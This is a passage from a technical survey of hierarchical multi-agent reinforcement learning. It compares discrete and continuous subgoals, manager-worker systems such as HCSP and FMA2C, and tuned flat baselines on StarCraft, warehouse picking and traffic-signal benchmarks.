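| **Discrete subgoals** | Factory vehicles: one of eight errands, carried out in primitive moves | Drone volleyball: one of seven skills, carried out with rotor thrusts |
| **Continuous subgoals** | HiMPo, foraging: a learned vector, followed by moves on a grid | HiMPo, exploration: a learned vector, followed by continuous movement |

HiMPo appears in both cells of the bottom row because its subgoals are vectors of real numbers in both tasks. FuN and HIRO also have continuous subgoals, but FuN's worker chooses from discrete joystick actions, while HIRO's moves joints with continuous actions.

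### Where FMH belongs

The manager's subgoals in FMH are discrete, with one message for each landmark. The workers' actions may also be discrete, even though the workers move smoothly around a flat world and learn with DDPG, which might suggest continuous actions. Ahilan and Dayan do not state in their 2019 paper what the workers' networks output, but in their 2020 paper they describe the same particle world as having continuous observations and discrete actions.

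The distinction between discrete and continuous actions is less clear-cut in the code of OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*. By default, an agent has five actions: stay still, or push in one of four directions. However, it submits its choice as five numbers, and the simulator subtracts opposing numbers to get the push. Submitting (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives a push at full strength. Submitting (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives a push in the same direction at half strength, unless the designer has turned on an option that rounds the numbers to a single action. An agent with officially discrete actions can therefore act continuously. The maintained version, Farama Foundation's *MPE*, includes several fixes, mostly to make the actions discrete by default.

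Whether this happened in the FMH experiments depends on how the researchers adapted DDPG. Its actor learns by following the slope of the critic's value, and there is no slope between "left" and "up". The usual solution is the Gumbel-Softmax, which *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Lowe and colleagues. They suggested it for discrete messages, and the 2018 paper applies it to all discrete actions. The network scores each option, adds random noise and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers change smoothly with the scores, so the actor has a slope to follow. In the "straight-through" version, which Ahilan and Dayan used in 2020, the agent carries out the single highest-scoring option and uses these numbers only for learning.

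So FMH most likely belongs with the factory vehicles, although its workers would have had graded pushes if the 2019 networks passed on their soft outputs. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) points out that the adaptation also gives biased estimates of the slope, and that a benchmarking study had suggested this bias as a reason for MADDPG's poor results in grid worlds. FMH and both its rivals build on DDPG, so the bias probably affected all three. This is another reason not to treat MADDPG as the best a flat team could do.

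### Comparing subgoals or proposing them

A manager with a short list can estimate the value of every subgoal and take the highest. The difficulty comes when it chooses for several workers together, because the number of combinations is the number of subtasks raised to the power of the number of agents. For the four factory vehicles with eight subtasks each, a full joint table has 8⁴ = 4,096 entries for every state:

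| Vehicles | Joint entries per state | Separate entries per state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 48 |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 64 |

The last column shows how many values a team needs if each vehicle has its own eight, as in QMIX. A policy network can achieve the same reduction with a separate set of outputs, or *head*, for each worker. The volleyball manager has three heads, one per drone, so it needs 21 outputs instead of 343 to choose one of seven skills for each drone.

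When the heads are sampled separately, one choice can't depend on the other. Suppose each of two heads assigns one robot to bin A or bin B, with a probability of one half for each bin. Both robots will go to the same bin half the time, even though one network produced both choices. A joint table could put all the probability on the two assignments that send the robots to different bins. Separate heads can still learn one of those two assignments, but training first has to favor one over the other.

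A continuous manager has no list to compare. It needs an actor to propose a subgoal g and a critic to estimate its value Q(s, g). With DDPG, the actor's parameters θ move along

∇θ μ(s) · ∇g Q(s, g), at g = μ(s)

where μ(s) is the subgoal that the actor proposes in state s. The second factor is the direction in which the critic's estimate rises, and the first shows how to change the parameters to move the subgoal that way.

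A continuous manager can get stuck on a worse subgoal where a discrete one would not. In the corridor, let a subgoal be a position from −10 (bin A) to +10 (bin B), and suppose the load in B is worth twice as much. The critic's estimate then has a low peak at −10 and a higher one at +10. An actor that starts by proposing −8 will shift to −10 and stay there unless random exploration takes it to the other side. A discrete manager with accurate values for "A" and "B" picks B.

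The continuous manager also needs a measure of distance so that its worker can be rewarded for getting close to the subgoal. Distance is easy to define in a corridor, but if a subgoal combines metres with joint angles, the designer has to decide how many degrees count as much as one metre. Like any manager that sets target states, the continuous manager may also set a target that its worker can't reach. If the target is position 14 and the corridor ends at 10, the best the robot can do is stay at the wall and receive a penalty of 4 at every step.

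In return, a manager with continuous actions can set precise subgoals. Dividing each axis of a three-dimensional target into just ten values gives 1,000 discrete subgoals, and estimating the value of each one independently would ignore how similar neighbouring targets are. The same applies to workers. Ten thrust levels for each of a drone's four rotors would make 10,000 discrete actions.

### Actions with a name and a number

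Many actions have a discrete part and a continuous part. In simulated robot soccer, a player chooses to kick, dribble, move or intercept, and a kick also needs a target and a speed. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Discrete-Continuous Hybrid Action Spaces* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) represents such a *hybrid* action as a pair (k, x), where k is the discrete action and x holds its continuous parameters.

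One way to handle an action with both a name and parameters is to divide the parameter values into a list of discrete choices, but the list soon becomes very long. Another is to make everything continuous, using a score for each name and a value for every parameter. In the soccer game, that means four scores and seven parameter values, or 11 numbers, for an action that uses at most three parameters.

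*Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) introduced P-DQN, a single-agent method that avoids both conversions. One network proposes the best parameters for each named action, and a second estimates the value of each action with those parameters. If the second network values "kick to the left corner at speed 2" at 0.6 and "dribble to the penalty spot" at 0.7, the agent dribbles.

Fu and colleagues built two versions for teams. Deep MAPQN gives each agent a P-DQN and combines the agents' values with a mixing network, as QMIX does. Its drawback is that each agent must compute parameters for all its discrete actions, including those it won't use.

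The hierarchical version, Deep MAHHQN, reverses the order:

1. The agent's high-level network values each named action from the agent's own observation and picks one.
2. Its low-level network receives the observation and the chosen name, and outputs the parameters for that action only.

During training, a mixing network combines the agents' high-level values, and each low-level network has a critic that takes every agent's names and parameters as input. The hierarchy separates what to do from how to do it, but the high level chooses at every step. It therefore has no temporal abstraction and is not a manager in this report's sense.

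The high level still faces a manager's usual problem with an unskilled worker, because the value of "kick" depends on where the low level aims, and its aim is poor early in training. Fu and colleagues therefore train the low level alone at first, much as FMH trains its workers first. They also feed the low level's current parameters into the high level's mixing network.

They tested both methods on two soccer tasks, in which two agents either defended against one attacker or attacked against one goalkeeper. Both methods did much better than independent P-DQN agents. In defence, one agent learned to guard the goal while the other went for the ball, whereas the independent agents tended to do the same thing as each other. In attack, the independent agents dribbled the ball somewhere and stopped without shooting.

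The third test was *Ghost Story*, an online game in which three heroes fought three built-in opponents. Each hero had five kinds of action, four of which required a target position. Deep MAPQN and the hierarchical Deep MAHHQN both won more than 75 per cent of games, with Deep MAHHQN doing slightly better. Deep MAHHQN also trained in under a day, while Deep MAPQN took about three days on the same type of graphics card. This difference is plausible because Deep MAPQN computes up to 12 target positions for the three heroes at each decision, while Deep MAHHQN computes at most three.

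The speed advantage is the best evidence here for the hierarchy. The small difference in win rate is harder to attribute because the two methods also use different critics. Fu and colleagues compared their methods only with independent P-DQN, so the results show that coordinated training helps, but not that a hybrid action space works better than a list of targets. Later methods include hybrid versions of MADDPG and soft actor-critic, both from *A further exploration of deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Action Space* (2022).

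### Named skills above spinning rotors

Drone volleyball is a demanding test for hierarchies that layer discrete choices over continuous control. Two teams of three simulated drones with rackets play on a 6 by 12 metre court with a net at the official height of 2.43 metres. A team may hit the ball up to three times before returning it, and no drone may hit it twice in a row.

Each team in Zhang and colleagues' system, HCSP (hierarchical co-self-play), has one manager that sees all six drones and the ball. It decides only when a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net, and then assigns each of its drones one of seven skills: serve, receive, pass, set, attack, hover or go to a place. Some skills come with further instructions, such as whether to attack left or right, and two need a three-coordinate target position. Each drone sets its rotor thrusts 50 times a second, or up to 750 times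 in a 15-second rally. It sees the ball and its own state, but not the other drones.

In the first of three training stages, the drones learn each skill separately with PPO and hand-designed rewards. The skills have to fit together, so a drone practises attacking after a teammate has set the ball, and practises hovering from wherever an attack leaves it. Zhang and colleagues call this *policy chaining*. When they trained one policy to attack and then hover, it learned only to attack.

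In the second stage, the skills stay fixed while the manager learns by playing against earlier versions of itself. It receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, both scaled by a constant, and a bonus whenever its team hits the ball. The manager makes no decision on most of the simulator's time steps, so the researchers train it only on the steps where it does, and add up the rewards in between. This is the semi-Markov treatment of long actions again. Managers trained this way won 90.5 per cent of games against managers trained on ordinary samples.

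In the third stage, both levels learn together. The drones receive the manager's reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of the skill. Zhang and colleagues dropped the hand-designed rewards because these could mislead in a real game, where an opponent may intercept a ball that looks certain to land. Once the team wins often enough, its new skills are added to the list.

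A discrete list of skills is inconvenient to extend because a longer list needs more manager outputs. The researchers therefore train a new manager from scratch each time the list grows. A manager that described skills with a continuous vector could keep the same outputs, although it would still have to learn what the new vectors did.

The finished team played 500 games against each opponent, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs:

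| HCSP after stage three against | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| Average of five baselines | 82.9 |
| Bot, a rule-based hierarchy | 71 |
| HCSP after stage two | 71.5 |

The other four baselines were flat teams trained by different forms of self-play. The average implies that HCSP won about 86 per cent of its games against them. Zhang and colleagues also built a tougher opponent by mixing the strongest of ten sampled policies. The stage-two team won 31.4 per cent of games against it, and the stage-three team won 47.6 per cent.

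The third stage also changed what a skill did. At first, the drones always used all three hits (pass, set and attack). After joint training, the drone meant to set the ball for a teammate sometimes tipped it straight over the net, and the manager learned to leave the would-be attacker hovering. The skill was still listed as "set", so a discrete subgoal does not have to fix the worker's behaviour permanently.

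The win rates are weaker evidence for discrete subgoals than for HCSP as a whole. HCSP began with seven skills that the researchers had defined and designed rewards for by hand, and the flat teams had no such skills. Bot is a fairer opponent because it also has a hierarchy, but every version of HCSP chooses from named skills, so none of these matches tests continuous subgoals. The results also come from a simulator that gives the team exact positions and speeds. Zhang and colleagues report promising early trials on real drones, but do not expect the trained policies to transfer without further work.

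### The nearest thing to a controlled test

Paolo and colleagues tested some managers that pick one combination of commands from a list and others that send two continuous numbers to each subordinate. The three-level teams that matched the hand-written rule in the covering task included both kinds of manager, so the number of levels seems to have mattered more than the type of command.

This is weak evidence, though. The managers with continuous commands also used a different learning algorithm, MAPPO instead of PPO. The paper is also inconsistent, since its later analysis gives every agent in this task five discrete actions.

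For workers, Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of two continuous action spaces in drone volleyball. Controlling each rotor separately worked slightly better than setting total thrust and rotation rates, so the choice of action space can matter even when both options are continuous.

The comparisons above use different tasks and algorithms, so they can show which methods a given action space allows, but not how much the choice of space itself affects the score. A researcher could easily test this with Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference*, a particle-world task in which two agents guide each other to landmarks. It supports both discrete and continuous actions, so the same hierarchy could be trained on it twice, changing only the type of action.

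## Does a hierarchy beat a well-tuned flat learner?

Most of the hierarchies described so far beat the flat learners their designers chose, but those flat learners usually lacked more than a manager. They had no list of subgoals, no hand-designed rewards or no time to practise skills. To see what the hierarchy itself adds, it helps to separate four benefits that researchers claim for it:

- learning over longer spans, because a reward has fewer decisions to travel back through;
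- better exploration, because an agent that tries random subgoals gets further than one that tries random single steps;
- easier credit assignment, because a few meaningful decisions are easier to judge than hundreds of small movements;
- reusable skills, because a worker trained on one task can help with the next.

A hierarchy could have any of these without the others, and a flat learner might get some of them more cheaply.

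### What a hierarchy adds for one robot

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested all of these except reusable skills. The main hierarchy they tested was HIRO, which came from earlier work led by Nachum. A simulated ant had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, push a small block to a target, or do the same in a maze. The hierarchies performed well, while flat agents with the same learning algorithm made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

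HIRO's manager normally chooses a subgoal every ten steps, so each record it learns from covers ten steps, and the robot pursues each subgoal for ten steps while exploring. The researchers varied these two lengths separately. Cutting the records to one step badly hurt performance on the corridor and obstacle tasks, but among longer records, the longest were not clearly better. Pursuing each subgoal for longer tended to help in three of the four tasks. Yet even with a new subgoal at every step, the hierarchy often made some progress where flat agents had made none.

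A flat learner can also learn over longer spans with *multi-step rewards*, which replace the single reward in the Q-learning update with the sum of the next few. In the corridor with one robot and one bin, the reward would reach the first decision after 8 successes with three-step updates, instead of 22. Multi-step rewards alone were not enough for the flat ants, which still had almost no successes to learn from.

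In the next experiment, a flat "shadow" agent trained on a mixture of its own experience (70 per cent) and HIRO's (30 per cent). With three-step rewards, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent could therefore learn to choose the forces at the robot's joints directly when HIRO had found useful experience for it. This counts against the idea that subgoals make credit assignment much easier, at least for a single robot.

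Exploration was the remaining explanation, so Nachum and colleagues built two ways for flat agents to explore like a hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trains one agent on the task and another to reach random positions. Every few steps, the system randomly picks which agent controls the robot, with a one-in-five chance of picking the explorer. Switching Ensemble trains five agents on the task and switches between them at random. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, and both usually did worse if they switched at every step. Both methods and HIRO also did worse when all their policies had to share a single network.

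I would not call Explore & Exploit entirely flat, though.

Its explorer is effectively a worker, because it is rewarded for reaching positions. The researchers chose which coordinates counted as a position, as they did for HIRO, but no manager learns which positions to pick. The result is good evidence that these tasks did not need a learned manager, but weaker evidence against subgoals.

Nicholas Jong and colleagues had already tested options in grid worlds in 2008 and likewise found that exploration was a key benefit. This benefit depended on options designed with a lot of knowledge of the task, however, and flat learners could get most of the other gains by storing and reusing old experience.

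Better exploration can't be the only advantage of a hierarchy, however. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studies offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does no exploring. Hierarchical policies still learned much better than flat ones from large datasets in difficult environments. Even with a perfect value function, a flat policy has to learn the best first step towards very distant goals, and that step can depend on the layout of the whole environment. Whether a hierarchy outperforms a flat learner may also depend on scale. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained hierarchical agents on 30 billion frames of the game *NetHack*, and these agents did clearly better than flat ones.

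All of these experiments involve a single agent, so they don't test whether a hierarchy helps agents divide labour. Two robots that explore well still have to decide which of them takes which bin, and a shadow agent has no teammates whose mistakes could be confused with its own. The 2019 study also didn't examine the transfer of skills to new tasks, the benefit that Dayan and Hinton thought would justify the effort of learning them.

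### How good can a flat team be?

For several years, researchers tested new team methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. QMIX was the usual flat baseline, and many later methods beat it. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the newer methods owed part of their success to better settings. They tuned QMIX for each battle without changing its basic design:

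| Battle | Wins with standard settings (%) | Wins after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | 0 | 100 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0 | 93 |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 3 | 93 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 56 | 100 |

The changes included a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into network updates), a wider network, passing rewards back over several steps, and longer random exploration. The last two do without a hierarchy what HIRO's hierarchy had done for the ant. They were also easy to get wrong. In the battle against eight zealots, for example, exploring for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 helped a great deal, but learning collapsed at 1,000,000.

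Hu and colleagues then tuned every method in the same way and gave each 10 million samples and five runs. QMIX won 94.9 per cent of the harder battles on average. Four other methods that combine agents' values, including the simpler VDN and the more elaborate weighted QMIX, averaged between 90.5 and 92.7 per cent. None of these methods is a manager-worker hierarchy, but the result casts doubt on any hierarchy's lead over QMIX with standard settings. HAVEN's lead in StarCraft is hard to interpret without knowing how much its designers tuned QMIX.

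*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares MAPPO with RODE, a closer relative of manager-worker systems. In RODE, each agent picks a role every few steps, and the role restricts which actions the agent can take. With the same number of samples, MAPPO did as well as RODE or better in 10 of 14 battle scenarios. It won 94 per cent of battles in the corridor scenario, against RODE's 66 per cent, but only 52 per cent of those in MMM2, against RODE's 90 per cent. With up to 10 million samples, MAPPO's win rate in MMM2 rose to 91 per cent.

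That comparison isn't quite even. The RODE figures come from RODE's own paper, so the two methods weren't tuned equally. They had equal samples in one set of results, but the later MAPPO figures used more. The comparison does show that a flat team can compete with a role-based one, though roles may still speed up learning in some battles.

Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and MADDPG with a search as large as the one for PPO. MAPPO beat MADDPG on the basic speaker-listener task, where FMH had only tied with MADDPG. FMH's large leads came in versions of the task with more landmarks and listeners, which the PPO study did not include, so it is unclear how much of those leads would remain against a stronger flat baseline.

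Even an equal search can miss good settings. Against the eight zealots, the QMIX that Yu and colleagues tuned won 9 per cent of battles. Hu and colleagues reached 84 per cent with QMIX, using the same group of settings for nearly all battles. Some of the gap may be due to Hu and colleagues using a newer version of the game than most earlier work. But a reader who saw only the lower figure would conclude that QMIX could not do the task.

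### Why researchers replaced the StarCraft benchmark

By 2022 the best flat methods were winning nearly every battle, which left little room for a better method to show an advantage. More seriously, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) found that agents could often win without any information about where the enemy was. In several battles, agents that could see only their own identity and the number of steps since the start won as often as agents with normal observations. There were only four battles in which training agents this way produced no good policy.

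In the old benchmark, every battle began with the same units in almost the same places, so a team could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. That makes the benchmark a poor test of a manager, whose job is to respond to the situation. Units could also usually see most of what mattered to them.

SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions, and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. Agents that see only the step count can no longer learn a good policy. With 10 million steps and three runs per method, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, though MAPPO was still improving in some of the larger battles. Both won roughly half of the even battles and very few of those with 20 units against 23.

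In an optional version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it, so teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some battles when everyone could see the enemy, but struggled when only the first agent could. This is a clear weakness of flat teams, and a manager that pooled observations might help. However, Ellis and colleagues tested no hierarchies, and a manager that received everyone's observations during a battle would be solving an easier problem than agents that cannot communicate.

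### Where flat teams still fail

Defenders of hierarchies can point out that StarCraft's usual reward gives a team something for every bit of damage it deals. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. Independent PPO and MAPPO then won almost no battles in four of the five main scenarios. One of those four was a battle with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, which MAPPO wins every time with the usual reward.

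Methods that use subgoals did no better. MASER picks subgoals for individual agents from stored experience, and LAGMA guides agents along sequences of goals, but both had negligible win rates in that battle. The successful method was flat. Each agent learns to estimate how likely an action is to produce a given team outcome by comparing outcomes that followed the action with outcomes drawn at random. It can learn this even from defeats, because every battle ends in some outcome. The agent then picks actions that make the desired outcome, zero enemy health, more likely. Agents trained this way won 60 per cent of battles after 5 million steps.

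Nimonkar and colleagues gave the flat team total enemy health as the quantity that mattered, while the baselines received only the win signal. They report that the method still works when they relax the requirement to specify this quantity. The experiment shows that ordinary flat learners fail when rewards are very rare, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy would solve the problem.

A wider benchmark, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025), supports the same conclusion. It compared 11 methods on cooperative tasks, with equal training steps within each task and five runs. Standard flat methods were the most consistent. In a foraging task with five agents on a 20-by-20 grid, the flat actor-critic method MAA2C scored 0.78 and MASER scored 0.01. The paper attributes MASER's low score to its choice of subgoals, which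 relies on Q-values that mean little before agents have found any reward. MASER got the best score in one task, where four agents had to stand on pressure plates to open doors for each other, but it did badly with six agents.

Every method failed on some tasks, including one *Overcooked* kitchen, and most scored very low in the largest warehouses. MASER has no learned manager, so its failures don't show that a full hierarchy would fail on these tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used default settings or those recommended by each method's designers, without tuning them for each task.

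Recent studies of full hierarchies report large gains, but over weaker baselines. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hierarchical teams won more than 80 per cent of battles with ten aircraft a side and clearly outperformed a flat model. The flat model could observe everything, but it was trained without the hierarchy's gradual curriculum or league of opponents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) found that performance dropped sharply when the manager was replaced by a single agent controlling every vehicle. Such an agent faces an enormous number of joint actions, which a flat team with separate policies would avoid.

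HiMPo's foraging game is better evidence for hierarchies because the flat PPO teams learned only to eat, although a longer horizon might have helped those teams too.

### What a fair test needs

None of these team studies compares a full manager-worker hierarchy with a flat team on equal terms. A test that did so would need:

- **The same prior knowledge.** If the workers have a list of subgoals, hand-designed rewards or a curriculum, the flat team should get the same information in a form it can use, such as extra rewards.
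- **The same number of samples, including pretraining.** FMH's training totals include the time its workers spent practising, but many savings from reused skills leave out the cost of learning them. Klissarov and colleagues suggest asking how long an agent must use a hierarchy before it repays the cost of discovering it. Computing time matters too: in the foraging tasks, MASER took about 18 hours to train and MAA2C about one.
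- **Tuned baselines.** Both sides need an equally thorough search for good settings, and the flat team's score should be checked against the best published result for the same task.
- **Enough random seeds.** In the battle of eight mixed units against nine, MAPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 34 points over six runs. If two methods both varied that much, it would take about 180 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

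## How do these hierarchies fare in warehouses, traffic and delivery?

Most of the tests so far took place in games and small artificial worlds. Warehouses, traffic lights and delivery fleets are closer to work that somebody would pay for. A new method there has to beat more than other learners, because companies and cities already have rules that work. In each application below, a manager makes a broad choice and workers fill in the detail:

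| | Order picking | Traffic signals | Drone and ground delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The manager chooses** | A zone for each picker and vehicle | A direction of traffic flow for each region | Air or ground for each order |
| **The workers choose** | A location in the zone | Which lanes get a green light | Which vehicle takes which order |
| **The test** | Simulated warehouses, some modelled on customers' sites | Simulated streets, some with traffic based on real data | Simulated vehicles, real order records |

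None of the papers reports a run outside a simulator.

### Zones in a warehouse

Order picking means collecting the items on customers' orders from the shelves. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic et al., 2022) envisions dozens of mobile robots and human pickers doing this together. If a person has to load each item onto a vehicle, the person and the vehicle must reach the shelf at about the same time, or one has to wait for the other. The industry usually coordinates this with hand-written rules, which take a lot of engineering to adapt to each warehouse.

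The manager assigns each picker and vehicle to a zone, and each worker then chooses a location inside its zone. If a warehouse has 1,000 locations in 20 equal zones, a worker compares 50 locations for each choice, while a flat learner compares all 1,000.

The zone limits the worker's choices but doesn't change its reward, so there is no intrinsic reward and the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh obedience against the task. RODE's roles restrict StarCraft agents similarly. But a worker cannot correct a bad order, because it cannot choose the better locations outside its zone.

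The hierarchical teams achieved higher pick rates than several established industry rules across a range of warehouse layouts, and they needed less experience to learn than flat teams. But in the smallest warehouse, a flat team of independent actor-critic learners had the highest pick rate. This makes sense if zones help mainly by shortening a long list of locations, since a small warehouse already has a short list.

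The tests used two simulators, one from the warehouse automation company Dematic and one called TA-RWARE. The human pickers were also simulated. Real pickers may take breaks, stop to talk or ignore an instruction they think is wrong.

A manager also needs to communicate with its workers. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) divide the robots into groups, each coordinated centrally. When messages fail to arrive, a network in each group estimates the missing information. In simulation, this method improved task completion, and communication grew more slowly as the team got larger.

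### A manager for each part of the city

In traffic signal control, each intersection can be a worker and each district can have a manager. Ma and Wu (2020), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built such a system, FMA2C, by extending a flat method called MA2C. In MA2C, each intersection's agent observes traffic at neighbouring intersections and adds part of their rewards to its own. This coordinates adjacent intersections, but a stream of cars may travel well beyond them, across a large part of the city.

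FMA2C's designers divide the road network into connected regions by hand. They split a 4-by-4 grid into four regions of four intersections, and 30 intersections in Monaco into regions of 10, 8, 6 and 6. Every five seconds, the system does the following:

1. Each manager observes how many vehicles are approaching on the roads that link its region to others, sorted by compass direction.
2. It picks one of four combinations of north-south and east-west flow as the subgoal for its region.
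3. Each worker observes the approaching vehicles in every lane and how long the first one has waited. It then picks one of five settings for its lights.

The managers make decisions as often as the workers do, so they are not quite managers in the strict sense used so far. This hierarchy divides the labour without shortening the sequence of decisions.

A worker's reward has four parts:

own traffic + obedience + 0.75 × (neighbours' traffic and obedience) + manager's reward

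The traffic term in the worker's reward penalises approaching vehicles and waiting time. The obedience term uses the cosine similarity from FuN, here between the subgoal and the change in what the worker observes. Only neighbours in the same region count toward the worker's reward. The manager's reward rises when vehicles reach their destinations and when traffic in the region moves freely. This design largely abandons reward hiding, because workers are rewarded for traffic conditions as well as for obeying the manager.

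Ma and Wu trained the system in the SUMO traffic simulator. They then tested it on the grid with heavier traffic, with traffic in new directions and with some roads removed. They also tested it on Monaco's road network. "Greedy" is a simple rule that favours the lanes with the most approaching vehicles.

| Test | Queue (vehicles): FMA2C | MA2C | Greedy | Trip delay (seconds): FMA2C | MA2C | Greedy |
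|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier traffic | 1.72 | 2.35 | 5.09 | 328 | 398 | 296 |
| New directions | 1.69 | 2.23 | 4.78 | 323 | 374 | 241 |
| Roads removed | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 216 | 296 | 225 |
| Monaco | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 89 | 201 | 95 |

Greedy's short trip delays in the first two rows are misleading because it kept some lanes moving while others hardly moved. It left 177 vehicles waiting more than 2,000 seconds, compared with one under FMA2C.

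MA2C is the more informative baseline, because FMA2C is MA2C with managers added. The managers increased training time by only about 8 per cent. But they also brought a new reward, for arrivals and free-moving traffic, which a flat team could have received without any subgoals, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the subgoals from the effect of the reward.

### Redrawing the regions

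Fixed regions work badly when a traffic jam lies across the border between two of them, because neither region's manager is responsible for the whole jam. *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control* (Ma and Wu, 2022) describes AFMRL, a system whose regions change with the traffic. AFMRL looks for borders that few vehicles cross. For each region, it divides the flow across the border by the total flow on the region's roads, counting roads inside the region twice, once from each end. The sum of these ratios over all regions is the *normalised cut*, and a lower value is better.

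In a square of four intersections, the two east-west roads carry 50 vehicles each and the two north-south roads carry 10 each. If each row is a region, 20 vehicles cross the border and each region's total is 2 × 50 + 20 = 120, so the normalised cut is 20/120 + 20/120, or about 0.33. If each column is a region, 100 vehicles cross, the totals are again 120, and the cut is about 1.67. Rows are the better division because their cut is lower. If the heavy traffic later shifts to the north-south roads, columns become better.

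Ma and Wu tried two ways of finding good regions. One is a neural network that assigns each intersection to a region directly. The other is a tree search that starts with the whole city as one region and repeatedly splits a region in two. The search relies mainly on the normalised cut at first, then increasingly on a second network that learns to predict the reward a division will bring. They trained the managers with a version of QMIX adapted to let the number of regions vary.

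The next table gives average travel times in seconds. The tests ran in another simulator, CityFlow, with traffic based on surveillance camera data from Jinan and Hangzhou and on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The max-pressure rule balances queues between neighbouring intersections, and PressLight is a flat learner built on the same idea.

| Method | Synthetic grid | Jinan | Hangzhou | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
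| Max-pressure rule | 251 | 337 | 375 | 306 |
| PressLight | 262 | 309 | 336 | 231 |
| FMA2C, fixed regions | 265 | 303 | 335 | 248 |
| AFMRL, network | 274 | 299 | 330 | 223 |
| AFMRL, tree search | 229 | 279 | 318 | 180 |

With fixed regions, the feudal system was no better than PressLight, a good flat learner. It was slightly ahead in two places and behind in the other two. With tree search, it was the best method in all four places, and its travel times in Manhattan were 28 per cent lower than FMA2C's.

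AFMRL also trains its managers differently from FMA2C, so the improvement in the table can't be attributed to the new borders alone. A separate test on the grid changed only how regions were drawn. Fixed regions did worst, and the tree search came very close to a version that tried every possible division. The neural network sometimes put non-adjacent intersections in the same region.

### An outside test of the traffic managers

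Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested FMA2C and several other methods, none of which they had designed. They blocked lanes at random in SUMO and simulated how drivers slow down, change lanes and find other routes. Each cell below gives the average travel time in seconds, first in normal traffic and then with incidents. IDQN is a flat team of independent deep Q-learners.

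| Network | Fixed timing | Greedy | IDQN | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid | 205 / 214 | 145 / 161 | 146 / 192 | 216 / 234 |
| Cologne, 3 intersections | 76 / 117 | 135 / 158 | 92 / 150 | 88 / 127 |
| Cologne, 8 intersections | 115 / 129 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 102 | 98 / 109 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 intersections | 295 / 309 | 302 / 334 | 243 / 263 | 253 / 282 |

On the grid, FMA2C did worse than traffic lights on a fixed timer. It was the best of the learning methods on the small Cologne network, but the fixed timer did better there too. IDQN had shorter travel times than FMA2C on the other three networks, even with incidents, and trained for 100 episodes compared with FMA2C's 1,400.

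Nguyen and colleagues call FMA2C the most robust of the learners. Incidents lengthened its travel times by a smaller proportion than IDQN's on three of the four networks, but not in Ingolstadt. On the grid, however, this is mostly because FMA2C was already slow without incidents. A city would presumably care more about the travel times themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also note that learned signal control is still largely unused in real cities.

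### One target for 2,668 intersections

*HALO* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) scales the idea up to a simulated Manhattan with 2,668 sets of traffic lights. A single upper-level policy summarises traffic across the city and sends the same guidance vector to every intersection. Here the upper level does act less often than the lower level, once every ten steps.

It also sets targets for the network's total queue and total waiting time, each a little better than the policy predicts. If it predicts a total queue of 500 vehicles and the margin is 20, the target is 480. A result of 490 is penalized in proportion to the 10 extra vehicles, and a result of 470 is not penalized. Zhu and colleagues describe this as an adversarial game, but the training rule for the target rewards accurate prediction plus a fixed margin. This makes the upper level closer to a forecaster than to a manager that learns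 which targets work. The targets also do little for credit assignment, because no intersection can meet them alone.

Average travel times were 1.8 to 6.8 per cent lower than with the best competing method in each of three traffic patterns. Learning got much worse when the researchers removed the guidance and the targets together.

### Drones or ground vehicles

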